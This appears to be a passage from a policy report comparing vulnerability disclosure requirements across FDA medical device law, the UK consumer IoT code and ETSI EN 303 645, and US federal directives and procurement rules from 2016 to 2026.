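Congress also let the FDA add requirements by regulation and exempt types of device. It did not define coordinated disclosure or mention either ISO/IEC standard. The statute and the 2016 guidance compare as follows:

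| Matter | 2016 guidance | Section 524B |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Manufacturers of marketed devices with software | Anyone submitting a cyber device through the listed routes |
| Coordinated disclosure | Recommended, with an acknowledgement to the finder | Compulsory part of the plan, with no further detail |
| ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 | Named as useful resources | Not named |
| Warning to users | Within 30 days, as a condition of reporting relief | No separate deadline |
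| Repair of serious flaws | Within 60 days, as a condition of reporting relief | "As soon as possible" for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks |
| Repair of other flaws | Routine updates | Known unacceptable flaws on a "reasonably justified regular cycle" |
| Membership of a sharing body | Condition of reporting relief | Not mentioned |
| Software bill of materials | Not requested | Compulsory |

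The statute is binding, but it is vaguer about disclosure than the guidance. It requires a manufacturer to have some procedure for coordinated disclosure but not to publish a contact address, the only element that the 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 29147 requires in every disclosure policy. The manufacturer also submits its plan to the FDA rather than to the public. Most plans probably need a public contact anyway, because a manufacturer would find it hard to coordinate with researchers who cannot reach it.

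Congress went further than the ISO/IEC standards, which let a vendor decide which confirmed flaws to fix. Section 524B requires the manufacturer to make patches available for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and for critical ones. The manufacturer still has some control over the timetable, because it proposes the regular patch cycle and justifies it to the FDA.

The duty to file a plan arises only when a manufacturer submits an application, so it does not cover many devices already in hospitals until a change to them requires a new submission. Even a new sterilisation method can trigger the duty if it requires a submission and the manufacturer has never filed a plan. Congress expressly preserved the FDA's general powers over safety and effectiveness, which still apply to older devices that remain unchanged.

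### What the FDA now expects in a plan

The statute has little detail on disclosure, so manufacturers have to look to FDA guidance for it. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA writes that the disclosure procedures "could include" coordinated disclosure of flaws found by outsiders such as researchers and software suppliers, disclosure of flaws found by the manufacturer, and the steps for carrying out both. According to a footnote, these steps may include informing patients and customers.

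The FDA recommends that the wider plan name the responsible staff, the sources they will monitor and how often they will check them. The plan should also give a timeline for developing and releasing patches, with reasons. The FDA also asks manufacturers to track the share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each one took to patch and, where known, how long the patch took to reach devices in use. It asks for these figures, when available, in premarket submissions and in the annual reports for devices with premarket approval, whereas a vendor that follows ISO/IEC 30111 can keep them private.

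The 2026 guidance does not mention 29147 or 30111. For more on disclosure plans, it refers readers to the 2016 guidance, which still cites the 2014 edition of 29147 and the 2013 edition of 30111 and directs readers to an FDA database for current editions. A manufacturer that starts from the statute therefore has to go through two non-binding documents to reach the standards.

The FDA could have given the vulnerability disclosure standards more force by incorporating them into a regulation, as it did with ISO 13485, a standard on quality management for medical devices. That regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and makes the requirements of ISO 13485 compulsory. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency reissued its cybersecurity guidance the next day, mainly to match the regulation. *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission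 guidance* (DLA Piper, 2026) notes that the FDA used a procedure for minor changes and clarifications. The FDA had made a more substantial revision in June 2025, when it replaced its September 2023 guidance.

### Refusal and enforcement

The FDA can stop an application before full review begins by refusing to accept it. In a March 2023 notice, the FDA (2023) gave manufacturers about six months to adjust, stating that before 1 October it would generally not refuse an application solely because of the new requirements and would work with the applicant to fill the gaps. Won and Shapiro (2023) explain in *It's the Law Now* that section 524B was to be added to the agency's refuse-to-accept checklist on that date.

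An application that passes this check can still fail on substance. The 2026 guidance gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to the earlier product, and the 510(k) application would fail.

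Some duties continue after the sale. The FDA treats a breach of the security and patching requirements as a prohibited act under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which can lead to court action. It cites only those requirements, not the separate paragraph on the disclosure plan, so the clearest sanction for a missing plan is refusal of the application. The guidance includes no figures on how often the FDA has refused an application or taken a manufacturer to court under section 524B.

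An FDA compliance manual that took effect on 2 February 2026 has a cybersecurity section for inspectors to use before and during inspections, according to the consultancy Exponent (2026). The FDA's recommendations on how to comply with section 524B are still non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out.

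## 2018 to 2024: A British code of practice becomes ETSI EN 303 645

The FDA could attach disclosure to a review that medical device makers already had to pass, but makers of home cameras, baby monitors and smart plugs faced no comparable review. The British government started with a voluntary code of practice for them in 2018, which the European standards organisation ETSI turned into a standard, EN 303 645. Manufacturers that claim to follow the standard must publish a disclosure policy.

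### Mirai and the unguarded device

Around 2016, many connected household products shipped with the same password in every unit. Some had no way to install an update, and their makers often gave no address for reporting a flaw.

That year, attackers exploited these weaknesses with malware called Mirai. It scanned the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers, then tried to log in with about sixty common pairs of factory usernames and passwords. If a pair worked, the device joined a network of hijacked machines and began scanning for others. At its peak the network had several hundred thousand devices. On 21 October 2016 attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites, with traffic. For hours, many people in North America and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites.

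Most owners of the hijacked cameras noticed nothing, because the cameras kept working. The attack harmed Dyn and its customers, so neither the buyers nor the sellers of the cameras had much reason to pay for better security. Some owners could not have protected themselves anyway, because the manufacturer had built the password into the software.

Mirai is a better argument for banning default passwords than for disclosure policies, because attackers already knew the passwords and a contact address would not have stopped them. But a researcher who had spotted the problem earlier might well have found nobody to tell, especially if the brand had bought its electronics and software from a supplier unknown to customers.

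### Second of thirteen guidelines

The UK's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published a draft code in March 2018 and the final version, the *Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, on 14 October 2018. "IoT" stands for the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with a network connection. DCMS wrote the code with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

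The code has thirteen guidelines. Under the first three, companies should avoid default passwords, have a vulnerability disclosure policy and keep software updated. DCMS gave these three priority because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term. The other ten, listed in SAFECode's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, include secure communication, easy deletion of personal data and input validation.

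The NCSC later made a stronger claim, which appears in ITU's *PSTI (Product Security) regime*, a set of slides on the UK law that followed. It argued that the remaining requirements "would make minimal difference" if people cannot easily report vulnerabilities and users do not know whether their device still receives updates. The slides give no measurements to support this expert judgement. It is probably too strong for some of the other guidelines, since encrypting a camera's video protects its owner even if the maker has no contact page. The argument is more convincing over a product's whole life, as people discover new flaws.

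Under guideline 2, companies that provide connected devices and services "shall" offer a public point of contact as part of a disclosure policy, and they "should" act on disclosed vulnerabilities in a timely manner. DCMS had used "must" throughout the draft. Inside Global Tech's *IoT update the UK publishes a final version of its code of* (2018), a law firm's blog post, describes the new verbs as weaker, though only "should" is weaker than "must". ETSI does not allow its drafters to use "must", so the change made the text easier to turn into a standard, whether or not DCMS intended that. The code remained voluntary, and HackerOne's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), a bug bounty company's entry on guideline 2, classes it as "Recommended".

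### From technical specification to European standard

ETSI published its first version, the technical specification TS 103 645, in February 2019, four months after the British code. In June 2020 it issued an expanded version with 68 provisions as a European standard, EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020). National standards bodies had until 31 March 2021 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The first three subjects in the British code remained the first three in the European standard.

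Manufacturers could still ignore the standard, which was not a harmonised one.

Under provision 4-1, however, a manufacturer must record a justification for each recommendation that its product does not meet or that does not apply to the product. An annex provides a form for this. The manufacturer can publish the completed form or keep it on file until an assessor asks for it.

### The three provisions on vulnerability reports

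Section 5.2 of the standard covers reports of vulnerabilities:

- Provision 5.2-1 is mandatory. The manufacturer must publish a disclosure policy that includes contact information and timelines for two things: acknowledging a report, and giving status updates until the issue is resolved. ETSI does not set the length of either.
- Provision 5.2-2 is a recommendation to act on disclosed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner". The accompanying explanation puts the usual time for software at 90 days, including the patch and the notice about the issue. It allows that hardware can take considerably longer, and that a fix takes more time to reach devices in people's homes than a company's own servers.
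- Provision 5.2-3 is a recommendation to keep looking for vulnerabilities and to fix them during the support period, which is the minimum time for which the manufacturer will provide security updates. It extends to products the company no longer makes. ETSI considers a list of all software components a prerequisite, because a company that does not know which components it has used cannot watch for flaws in them.

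The 90-day figure is the closest section 5.2 comes to a deadline for fixes, but it is weak because it only describes convention, in an explanatory passage attached to a recommendation. Still, neither ISO/IEC standard gives even a customary timeframe, and a finder can cite the figure when a manufacturer asks for a year.

ETSI expects finders to approach the affected company first and allows them to report to national authorities if that is not possible. If a flaw may affect many companies' products, an industry body can coordinate the response. This guidance is explanatory and not binding, as is ETSI's statement that manufacturers have "a duty of care" to people harmed by the lack of a disclosure programme.

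### What ETSI kept from ISO/IEC 29147

ETSI names ISO/IEC 29147 as the standard for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, but only as an informative reference, a category that it describes as "not necessary for the application of the present document". ISO/IEC 30111 is not on the list of references. A manufacturer can therefore meet provision 5.2-1 without opening either text. The overlap is as follows:

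| Matter | ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) and 30111 (2019) | EN 303 645 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for reports | Required in the policy | Required in the policy |
| When the finder will hear back | Recommended in the policy | Required in the policy, with no set length |
| Secure channel for reports | Recommended | Not in section 5.2 |
| What to put in a report, scope, credit | Recommended | Not in section 5.2 |
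| Promise not to sue finders | Optional | Not in section 5.2 |
| Publication date | Optional in the policy | Not in section 5.2 |
| Advisory | Sixteen listed elements | Mentions notice of the issue, with no list of contents |
| Internal handling | Six phases and a written internal policy | No phases |
| Time to fix | The vendor sets its own target | "Timely", with 90 days as the convention for software |
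| Support period | None | The manufacturer must publish one but chooses its length |

ETSI dropped most of the ISO/IEC process but set a stricter minimum for the disclosure policy. An email address alone can meet the ISO/IEC minimum, while ETSI also requires the policy to tell finders how long they should expect to wait. This helps a finder judge whether a silent vendor is busy or has lost the message.

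The cuts mostly affect what happens after the first reply. None of the three provisions requires the manufacturer to discuss a publication date with the finder. A company could publish a compliant policy and send updates on time without telling the finder when it would be acceptable to go public.

ETSI EN 303 645 is also less clear than ISO/IEC 29147 about who has to act. ISO/IEC 29147 places its duties on whoever is responsible for remediating vulnerabilities. ETSI's "manufacturer" can be any relevant business in the supply chain, including an importer, a distributor or a component supplier. This definition reflects how companies build cheap cameras, but when several companies share the work, the standard does not settle which one publishes the disclosure policy.

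### How a laboratory checks a disclosure policy

Anyone can claim to follow EN 303 645, so ETSI published a test specification, TS 103 701, for checking such claims (*Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, 2021). According to ETSI, manufacturers, vendors and distributors can use it to assess their own products or can hire a laboratory.

Pandza and Meister (2020) describe the materials for an assessment in slides on the draft. The manufacturer first fills in the form from the standard's annex, stating which provisions its product meets. It then supplies extra information for testing, such as where it has published its policy. The assessor works through a catalogue of generic test cases covering every provision in the standard.

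Provision 5.2-1 is quick to assess. The assessor checks that anyone can access the stated location without a customer account or login, then looks there for the contact information and both timelines. If any of these is missing, the product fails the provision.

The camera company in the earlier example would have failed because its security page, as described, gave no timelines. Its quick reply to the customer would not have helped, since the provision covers what the manufacturer publishes. A competitor that promised a reply within seven days and then deleted every message could pass. The mandatory part of section 5.2 is therefore the easiest part to verify, while the quality of a company's response, which matters more to users, is left to recommendations.

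### Labels in Finland, Singapore, Germany and Japan

Governments soon gave manufacturers a commercial reason to go through such checks by offering official labels. Shoppers cannot tell from a camera's box whether its maker responds to researchers who report vulnerabilities, but they can recognise a label.

Finland's transport and communications agency, Traficom, launched its cybersecurity label in November 2019, when ETSI's text was still a technical specification. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency followed in October 2020 with a four-level scheme. The lowest level covers the same three subjects as the first three British guidelines, and a manufacturer can reach it by declaring that its product conforms. The top two involve laboratory testing.

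Germany created its voluntary IT Security Label by law in 2021 and opened it to consumer devices such as smart cameras and speakers the following year. The manufacturer declares that it meets the requirements, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British Standards Institution) checks whether the declaration is plausible and can examine the product later. The BSI's page *Consumer IoT* presents EN 303 645 as a set of requirements that manufacturers can implement voluntarily, and refers them to the label.

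Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency hosts an authorised translation of the 2020 standard, ETSI's *民生用 IoT機器のサイバーセキュリティ* (2020), and opened a four-level scheme called JC-STAR in March 2025. The UK's law on consumer devices had then been in force for almost a year, so Japan's voluntary label did not precede all legislation. Singapore's scheme was only partly voluntary, because from April 2021 it required home Wi-Fi routers to meet its lowest level. The label stayed optional for most other products.

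Singapore agreed with Finland in 2021 and with Germany in 2022 to recognise each other's labels. These agreements were easier to reach because all three countries had drawn on the same ETSI text. Manufacturers could reuse much of the same work in several markets, and the UK has since given some foreign labels a role in its law.

The standard also spread through certification and national adoption. IECEE's catalogue entry *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020) records that an international certification system for electrical products added EN 303 645 on 2 August 2023. Australia adopted the 2020 text unchanged as a national standard that November, according to Standards Australia's *Cyber security for consumer Internet of Things* (2023). Both steps made the text easier for laboratories and officials outside Europe to use, but neither required manufacturers to follow it.

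### The 2024 edition

In 2020, ETSI wrote that it expected future revisions to turn some recommendations into requirements as products became more secure. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), the January revision of TS 103 645 that prepared the way for the revised European standard, made no such change for vulnerability handling. It still recommends, rather than requires, timely action and continuous monitoring.

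ETSI said the revision aimed to improve "applicability and testability". It reworded provision 5.2-1 to clarify that the second timeline covers when the person who reported the issue will receive updates. But a new note allows different ways of expressing time, such as "7 days" and "quickly". Someone who reports an issue cannot work out from "quickly" when a reply is overdue, although an assessor can check that the policy contains the word.

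Other changes brought the text closer to the ISO/IEC model. The passage on the 90-day convention now mentions a properly documented process with clear responsibilities, which is roughly what ISO/IEC 30111 describes, though ETSI still does not cite that standard. For flaws that affect several manufacturers, ETSI refers readers to ISO's technical report on multi-party disclosure. It also refers them to its own *Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2022), which includes an example policy with timelines.

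ETSI adopted the revised European standard on 11 September 2024, and national bodies had until 30 June 2025 to withdraw conflicting texts, according to the preview in iTeh Standards' *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*. The June draft referred to an older format for exchanging vulnerability information, but the final text refers instead to the Common Security Advisory Framework, which lets customers' software read a manufacturer's advisories automatically.

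## 2020 to 2026: US federal agencies and their suppliers

The US government spends more than $700 billion a year on contracts, so its purchasing conditions can affect much more than its own orders. A company that changes its security process for a federal customer will often keep the change for its other customers. For example, a camera maker that set up a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities to win a federal order would have that address for home users too.

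A vulnerability disclosure requirement usually reaches suppliers in stages. First, Congress passes a law or the president signs an order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then writes detailed technical guidelines, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, tells agencies to follow them. Finally, officials add a clause to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, and contracting officers put that clause into contracts. Suppliers seldom have any obligation before this last stage, unless an agency has written its own terms into a contract.

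The US government imposed vulnerability disclosure requirements on its own agencies, but by late 2026 it had not added a general disclosure requirement for suppliers to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR).

### Agencies adopt disclosure policies for their own systems

In November 2016, the Department of Defense became the first federal agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which covered its public websites. A few months earlier, it had run a trial in which it paid invited hackers to find flaws. In the policy, the department set out what testing it allowed and promised not to start legal action against people who followed the rules in good faith. Probing a government computer without permission can be a crime, so without such a promise, people who found flaws had good reason not to report them.

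Most other agencies did not quickly follow. According to a notice on the legal news site JD Supra, agencies had no consistent approach in November 2019, when CISA released a draft order on the subject for comment. CISA issued the final order, *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), on 2 September 2020. Civilian agencies must obey such directives, which do not cover national security systems or certain defence and intelligence systems. OMB issued a companion memorandum, M-20-32, on the same day. It required agencies to plan how to extend their policies to all their internet-accessible systems.

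CISA gave agencies a timetable:

- Within 30 days, they had to list a monitored security contact for every .gov domain.
- By 1 March 2021, they had to publish a disclosure policy at a fixed address on their main website, covering at least one live system, and write internal procedures for handling reports.
- From June 2021, they had to add at least one system to the policy every 90 days.
- By 2 September 2022, the policy had to cover every internet-accessible system, including any that somebody had put online by accident.

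CISA cited both ISO/IEC standards as models and took its definition of disclosure from 29147. It then made compulsory several things that the standards only recommend or allow:

| Matter | ISO/IEC 29147 (2018) and 30111 (2019) | Directive 20-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for reports | Required in the policy | Required in the policy |
| Scope | Recommended | Required, and must grow to all internet-accessible systems |
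| What to put in a report | Recommended | Required |
| When the finder will hear back | Recommended | Required; CISA suggests three business days at most |
| Promise not to take legal action | Optional | Required for good-faith research |
| Publication by the finder | Timeline optional | Agency may ask for a reasonable delay, but no more |
| Time to fix | Vendor sets its own target | Agency sets its own target; CISA suggests 90 days at most |
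| Performance figures | Vendor may keep them private | Agency reports them to the government every quarter |

The promise about legal action is the largest change. CISA wrote that the government had a reputation among researchers for being defensive or litigious, and that some people might not report at all for fear of reprisal. The promise was probably easier to require of agencies than of companies, since the government was giving up only its own claims.

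Agencies must also accept anonymous reports, and they may not limit testing to US citizens or people they have vetted. They may not pass reported flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for government use. Without this rule, someone who reports a flaw to get a website fixed might worry that an intelligence agency would keep it for its own use.

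CISA set no deadline for fixing flaws. To support its emphasis on communication, it cited a survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. More than 90% of the researchers surveyed wanted some deadline, but only 18% of those who expected a timeline thought vendors should stick to it regardless of the bug's circumstances. Agencies must still report how many valid flaws have been open for more than 90 days and how long a typical repair takes, so CISA and OMB can see which agencies are slow.

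In the same month, NIST published Revision 5 of SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Entry RA-5(11) calls for a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. NIST included it in the starting set of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The accompanying explanation allows an organisation to ask people who report vulnerabilities for time to make repairs, but not for indefinite silence.

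This control also applies to some companies. FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, based its 2023 requirements on Revision 5 and included the reporting channel. Cloud providers that went through that process are probably the clearest example of suppliers with a federal disclosure duty.

The directive otherwise applies only to the agencies themselves. CISA told agencies that the directive gave them no authority to force a company they do business with to have a disclosure policy. If a supplier refuses to authorise testing of its service, the agency must leave that service out of its own policy. A finder who discovers a flaw in that service has to approach the supplier, under the supplier's policy if it has one.

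### The Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act

Congress addressed purchasing three months later with the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act, which became law on 4 December 2020. The Act covers devices with a network connection and at least one sensor or actuator (a part that acts on the physical world), such as security cameras and connected thermostats. Its definition excludes laptops and smartphones, but its sections on disclosure also cover agencies' information systems generally.

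Section 4, codified in the U.S. Code as *Security standards and guidelines for agencies on use and management*, gave NIST 90 days to publish standards and guidelines for agencies' use of connected devices, including minimum security requirements. OMB then had 180 days to check agencies' policies against them. NIST must review the guidelines at least every five years, and officials must revise the FAR "as necessary" to implement them.

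Section 5 brings in the ISO/IEC standards. The U.S. Code's *Guidelines on the disclosure process for security vulnerabilities relating to information systems* (2020) gave NIST 180 days to write guidelines for agencies and their contractors. The agency guidelines were to cover reporting, coordinating, publishing and receiving information about vulnerabilities in agency systems. The guidelines for contractors that provide those systems, and for their subcontractors at any tier, were to cover receiving reports and sharing information about fixes. The topics required for contractors are roughly those of ISO/IEC 29147 and do not include those of ISO/IEC 30111.

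NIST had to align the guidelines with both standards "to the maximum extent practicable", so it could depart from a clause that did not suit a government agency. It could also draw on "any other appropriate, relevant, and widely-used standard" instead. Congress added "or any successor standard", so ISO's plan to merge the two documents should cause little trouble. The duty to align falls on NIST, and section 5 does not require companies that sell to the government to follow either ISO/IEC standard.

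Section 6 was meant to put the guidance into practice. The U.S. Code's *Implementation of coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities relating to agency information systems* (2020) gave OMB two years to develop any policies or guidelines needed to address vulnerabilities in federal systems. Here too Congress ordered revision of the FAR "as necessary" but set no deadline, so officials could take years over a revision or decide that they did not need one.

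Section 7 requires a civilian agency's chief information officer to review each information technology contract before the agency signs or renews it. If the officer determines that using a connected device would prevent the agency from complying with NIST's guidelines, the agency may not buy or use the device or renew the contract. This applies to both the device guidelines under section 4 and the disclosure guidelines under section 5. The ban took effect on 4 December 2022.

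The head of the agency can waive the ban, according to *Internet of Things* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The chief information officer must first find that national security requires the waiver, that the agency needs the device for research, or that other effective methods secure it.

Congress gave suppliers a commercial reason to care about disclosure but no direct duty. A camera company with no contact address for vulnerability reports would not break the law, but it might lose a federal sale if an official noticed the gap, decided that it prevented compliance, and found no reason for a waiver.

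### How a report moves through the system NIST designed

NIST had until June 2021 to publish the disclosure guidelines but released only a draft that month. It published the final text, SP 800-216, *Recommendations for Federal Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* (Schaffer, Mell and colleagues, 2023), in May 2023, almost two years late. The document describes a structure with a central layer and a local one.

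The central layer is the Federal Coordination Body, a small group of government entities that are each responsible for part of the government. Responsibility is divided along existing lines, such as between military and civilian agencies. Members receive reports, identify the affected systems, pass the reports on and publish advisories.

The local layer consists of Vulnerability Disclosure Program Offices. An agency may have one or many, and each should sit as close as possible to the systems it covers, ideally inside an existing security office. An office can also be "virtual", with existing staff taking on the duties.

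Suppose someone applies for a permit on an agency's website and finds that changing a number in the web address brings up a stranger's application. Under the guidelines the report would travel like this:

1. The finder writes to a member of the Federal Coordination Body or directly to the agency's program office. If the office gets the report first, it sends the member a copy.
2. The recipient acknowledges the report. The member ranks it by how easily someone could exploit the flaw, how exposed government systems are, and how badly it could affect users.
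3. The member and the office work out which system and which software contain the flaw. This can take several rounds, because the website may depend on commercial or open-source components.
4. If the government wrote or supports the faulty software, the program office takes over. It helps the system's owner confirm the flaw, and then makes sure that the owner fixes it.
5. If a company or an open-source project wrote the software, the member or the office forwards the report to that developer. When nobody can identify the developer, the report goes to an industry coordinator. The member follows progress and keeps the finder informed.
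6. The office decides with the system's owner whether to publish an advisory. If the flaw affects several agencies, the coordinating member leads that decision.

An advisory is probably unnecessary when staff have already fixed a government system and found no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. But in the permit example, the finder has seen a stranger's personal data, and Schaffer and colleagues list possible exposure of such data as one reason to consider disclosing the flaw publicly.

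Most of this closely follows the ISO/IEC model. Program offices are to implement ISO/IEC 29147 and support the system owners who do the work described in ISO/IEC 30111. NIST presents its text as an addition to the standards and recommends that readers obtain them too.

ISO/IEC 30111 recommends rating a flaw's severity by its effect in a product's most common configuration, while NIST uses the highest severity found in any affected government system. Schaffer and colleagues explain that a vendor's product may run in many settings, whereas NIST is dealing with particular systems that agencies already operate. For example, a flaw that is trivial on most websites could be serious on one that handles benefit payments.

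NIST also used "should" for nearly everything in SP 800-216, and it defines the word almost as ISO/IEC do. CISA's 2020 directive is therefore still the compulsory minimum for most agencies, and SP 800-216 is advice on organising the work.

Congress had asked for guidelines for contractors and all their subcontractors, but the NIST document by Schaffer and colleagues gives much more guidance on how agencies should organise themselves than on what they expect from suppliers. Its section on contractors is a single sentence, which recommends that officials drafting contracts that support a federal system cover the handling and correction of vulnerabilities. Elsewhere, the document recommends that the owner of a product help users deal with vulnerabilities until the end of service, and offer a reasonable upgrade path if it won't repair every supported version.

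### Few signs that the purchase ban bites

For the ban to work, agencies need to know which connected devices they have. OMB told 23 civilian agencies to complete inventories by 30 September 2024 and to record how each device's security controls matched NIST's guidelines. In July 2024, three agencies told GAO they had finished. Ten more expected to meet the deadline, and another three expected to finish the following year. Six gave no date, and one said it had no such devices.

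NASA, the Department of Education and the Social Security Administration established their inventories between March and May 2026, according to GAO's updates. The departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs were still working on theirs that spring. Veterans Affairs runs a large network of hospitals, so it is likely to have more connected devices than most agencies.

Six agencies had reported granting waivers, but when GAO asked, officials at five said they should not have reported any. None of the six met the requirements. OMB had passed the figures to Congress without checking them. By July 2026, the count had fallen to zero.

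The lack of waivers probably means that chief information officers seldom make the determination that triggers the ban, since agencies don't need a waiver until the ban applies. It could also mean that every device agencies bought met NIST's guidelines, but GAO's findings fit the first explanation. In 2023, OMB reviewed the policies of six agencies, chosen because they were the most likely to have connected devices, and found that relatively few addressed how to select security requirements for those devices.

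NIST's device guidelines also make the ban fairly easy to avoid. If a device lacks a security feature, an agency can supply the feature through another system, put the device on a separate part of the network, or accept the risk if it falls within the agency's tolerance. These options are sensible for an agency that depends on old equipment, but they mean that a weak device, or a manufacturer that ignores vulnerability reports, does not necessarily "prevent" compliance.

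GAO has found no case in which an agency rejected a device because of its maker's disclosure practice, but GAO's 2024 audit looked at inventories and waivers, so it might have missed one. GAO's third and last report under the Act is due in December 2026.

### The purchasing rules remain unfinished

The ban applies to agencies directly, whatever the FAR contains. Contracting officers work from the FAR, however, and suppliers read its clauses to find out what they have to do. Several changes were under way in 2026:

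- The rule closest to the 2020 Act is a proposal of 3 October 2023, published in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023). It would write the ban on non-compliant devices into the FAR, and contracts for running federal information systems would have to specify security requirements for connected devices. GAO's description of the proposal mentions NIST's device guidelines but not SP 800-216. No final version appears to have followed in the three years since.
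- A second rule would make contractors report security incidents. The proposed version gave them eight hours for a first report and required updates every 72 hours, along with a software bill of materials. Morgan Lewis' *Cybersecurity Rules, GSA Fraud Referrals, and the Army’s Janus Program* (2026) reported a target date of September 2026 for the final rule, whose text had not yet appeared. An incident is something that has already happened to a system, so this rule would not by itself make a company accept reports of flaws from outsiders.
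- On 23 June 2026 officials proposed a broad rewrite of the FAR's security provisions. Cassidy, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*, describe bans on certain suppliers' products and rules for protecting sensitive government information, with 72 hours to report incidents involving it. The changes they describe do not include a duty to have a disclosure policy.

In these projects, officials were willing to put detailed security duties on contractors, with deadlines measured in hours, but they gave priority to breaches and banned suppliers. Vulnerability disclosure may have seemed less urgent because a missing contact address rarely causes a visible crisis, though it can cause a company to learn of a flaw too late.

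### A bill to require disclosure policies from contractors

Some members of Congress have tried to close the gap with a separate bill, the Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act, which would require contractors to adopt vulnerability disclosure policies consistent with NIST's guidelines. The two ISO/IEC standards would then apply to contractors indirectly, through those guidelines.

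The U.S. Senate's *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025* would give OMB 180 days to produce recommendations in consultation with CISA and other bodies. The requirements would then go into the contracting rules, with limited waivers for national security or research, according to the legislation site Modern Action. The Defense Department would have to require the same of its contractors, SecurityWeek reported. The department currently offers defence companies a free, voluntary disclosure programme.

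The bill has had support from both parties and from industry. Several large security and technology companies signed a letter urging Congress to pass it, citing the amount of sensitive data that contractors handle. Most companies of that size already have disclosure programmes, so the requirement would cost them little. A small contractor would have to find somebody to read the reports, some of which would be worthless. It could start with a web page and a monitored mailbox, but checking and repairing flaws is harder to do cheaply.

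Even so, the bill has not become law. An earlier Senate version cleared committee in November 2024 but went no further, according to CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors*. The House passed its version in March 2025, and Senators Mark Warner and James Lankford introduced a new Senate bill that May, according to *Warner, Lankford Introduce Legislation to Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity Measures* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). At the start of September 2026, Modern Action still listed the Senate bill as in committee. If this Congress does not act before it ends in January 2027, both versions will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

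### The attestation form, 2022 to 2026

For a while, the government used a form to ask software suppliers about disclosure. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, OMB issued memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022. It told agencies to collect signed statements from the producers of software they used, confirming that the companies followed certain secure development practices. The government approved a common form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

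In one line of the form, the producer had to confirm that it ran a vulnerability disclosure programme and that it reviewed and addressed reported flaws in a timely fashion. This requirement reached more companies than any other federal purchasing requirement on disclosure because it applied to much of the commercial software that agencies used and was not limited to connected devices. Nobody routinely checked the answers, but a company that knowingly gave a false one risked prosecution. A company that could not confirm a practice could still sell to the government if it explained how it was managing the risk and supplied a plan to adopt the practice.

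A second memorandum, M-23-16, had tied the deadlines to the form's approval. Agencies were to collect statements for critical software by June 2024 and for other covered software by September 2024.

The requirement lasted less than two years. In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to write the attestation process into the FAR, but President Trump removed that instruction in June. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in industry took this to mean the new administration disliked the form. On 23 January 2026, OMB director Russell Vought withdrew both memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware.

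Nobody had shown that the form made software safer, though there had been little time for it to do so. The complaint that it was burdensome is weaker, at least for established companies. Writing for the industry body SAFECode in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner said that SAFECode had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. However, SAFECode's members have mature security programmes, and a small firm might have found the form harder to complete.

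The withdrawal also removed part of the basis for a planned FAR rule. In a September 2025 agenda, DOD, GSA and NASA, the three agencies that issue the FAR, scheduled a proposed rule for June 2026 that would draw partly on the two memoranda. OMB had cancelled both memoranda by then.

Vought left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. An agency may keep using the form, and it may write contract terms that require a software bill of materials on request. A supplier's federal customers could therefore differ in whether they ask about vulnerability disclosure. NIST's guidance may help agencies that want to ask. *NIST Opens Updated IoT Security Guidance to Public Review*, a post by the compliance company Lazarus Alliance about a draft revision of the device guidelines, describes agencies requiring manufacturers to commit to support periods and procedures for responding to vulnerabilities.

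A supplier that promised in its contract to run a vulnerability disclosure programme and then ignored every report would be taking a serious risk. Morgan Lewis points out that the government enforces cybersecurity obligations under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. If the contract never mentioned disclosure, the supplier could ignore the reports without breaching any general federal purchasing rule.

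## 2021 to 2026: The UK makes a reporting contact compulsory for consumer devices

Since 29 April 2024, the UK has required manufacturers of most consumer devices that can connect to a network to publish a contact for security reports and state when people who report a problem will receive a reply. Manufacturers rarely have to fix the problems reported. In the United States, a company's duty to accept security reports still depends largely on which product it makes or whether a federal agency is buying.

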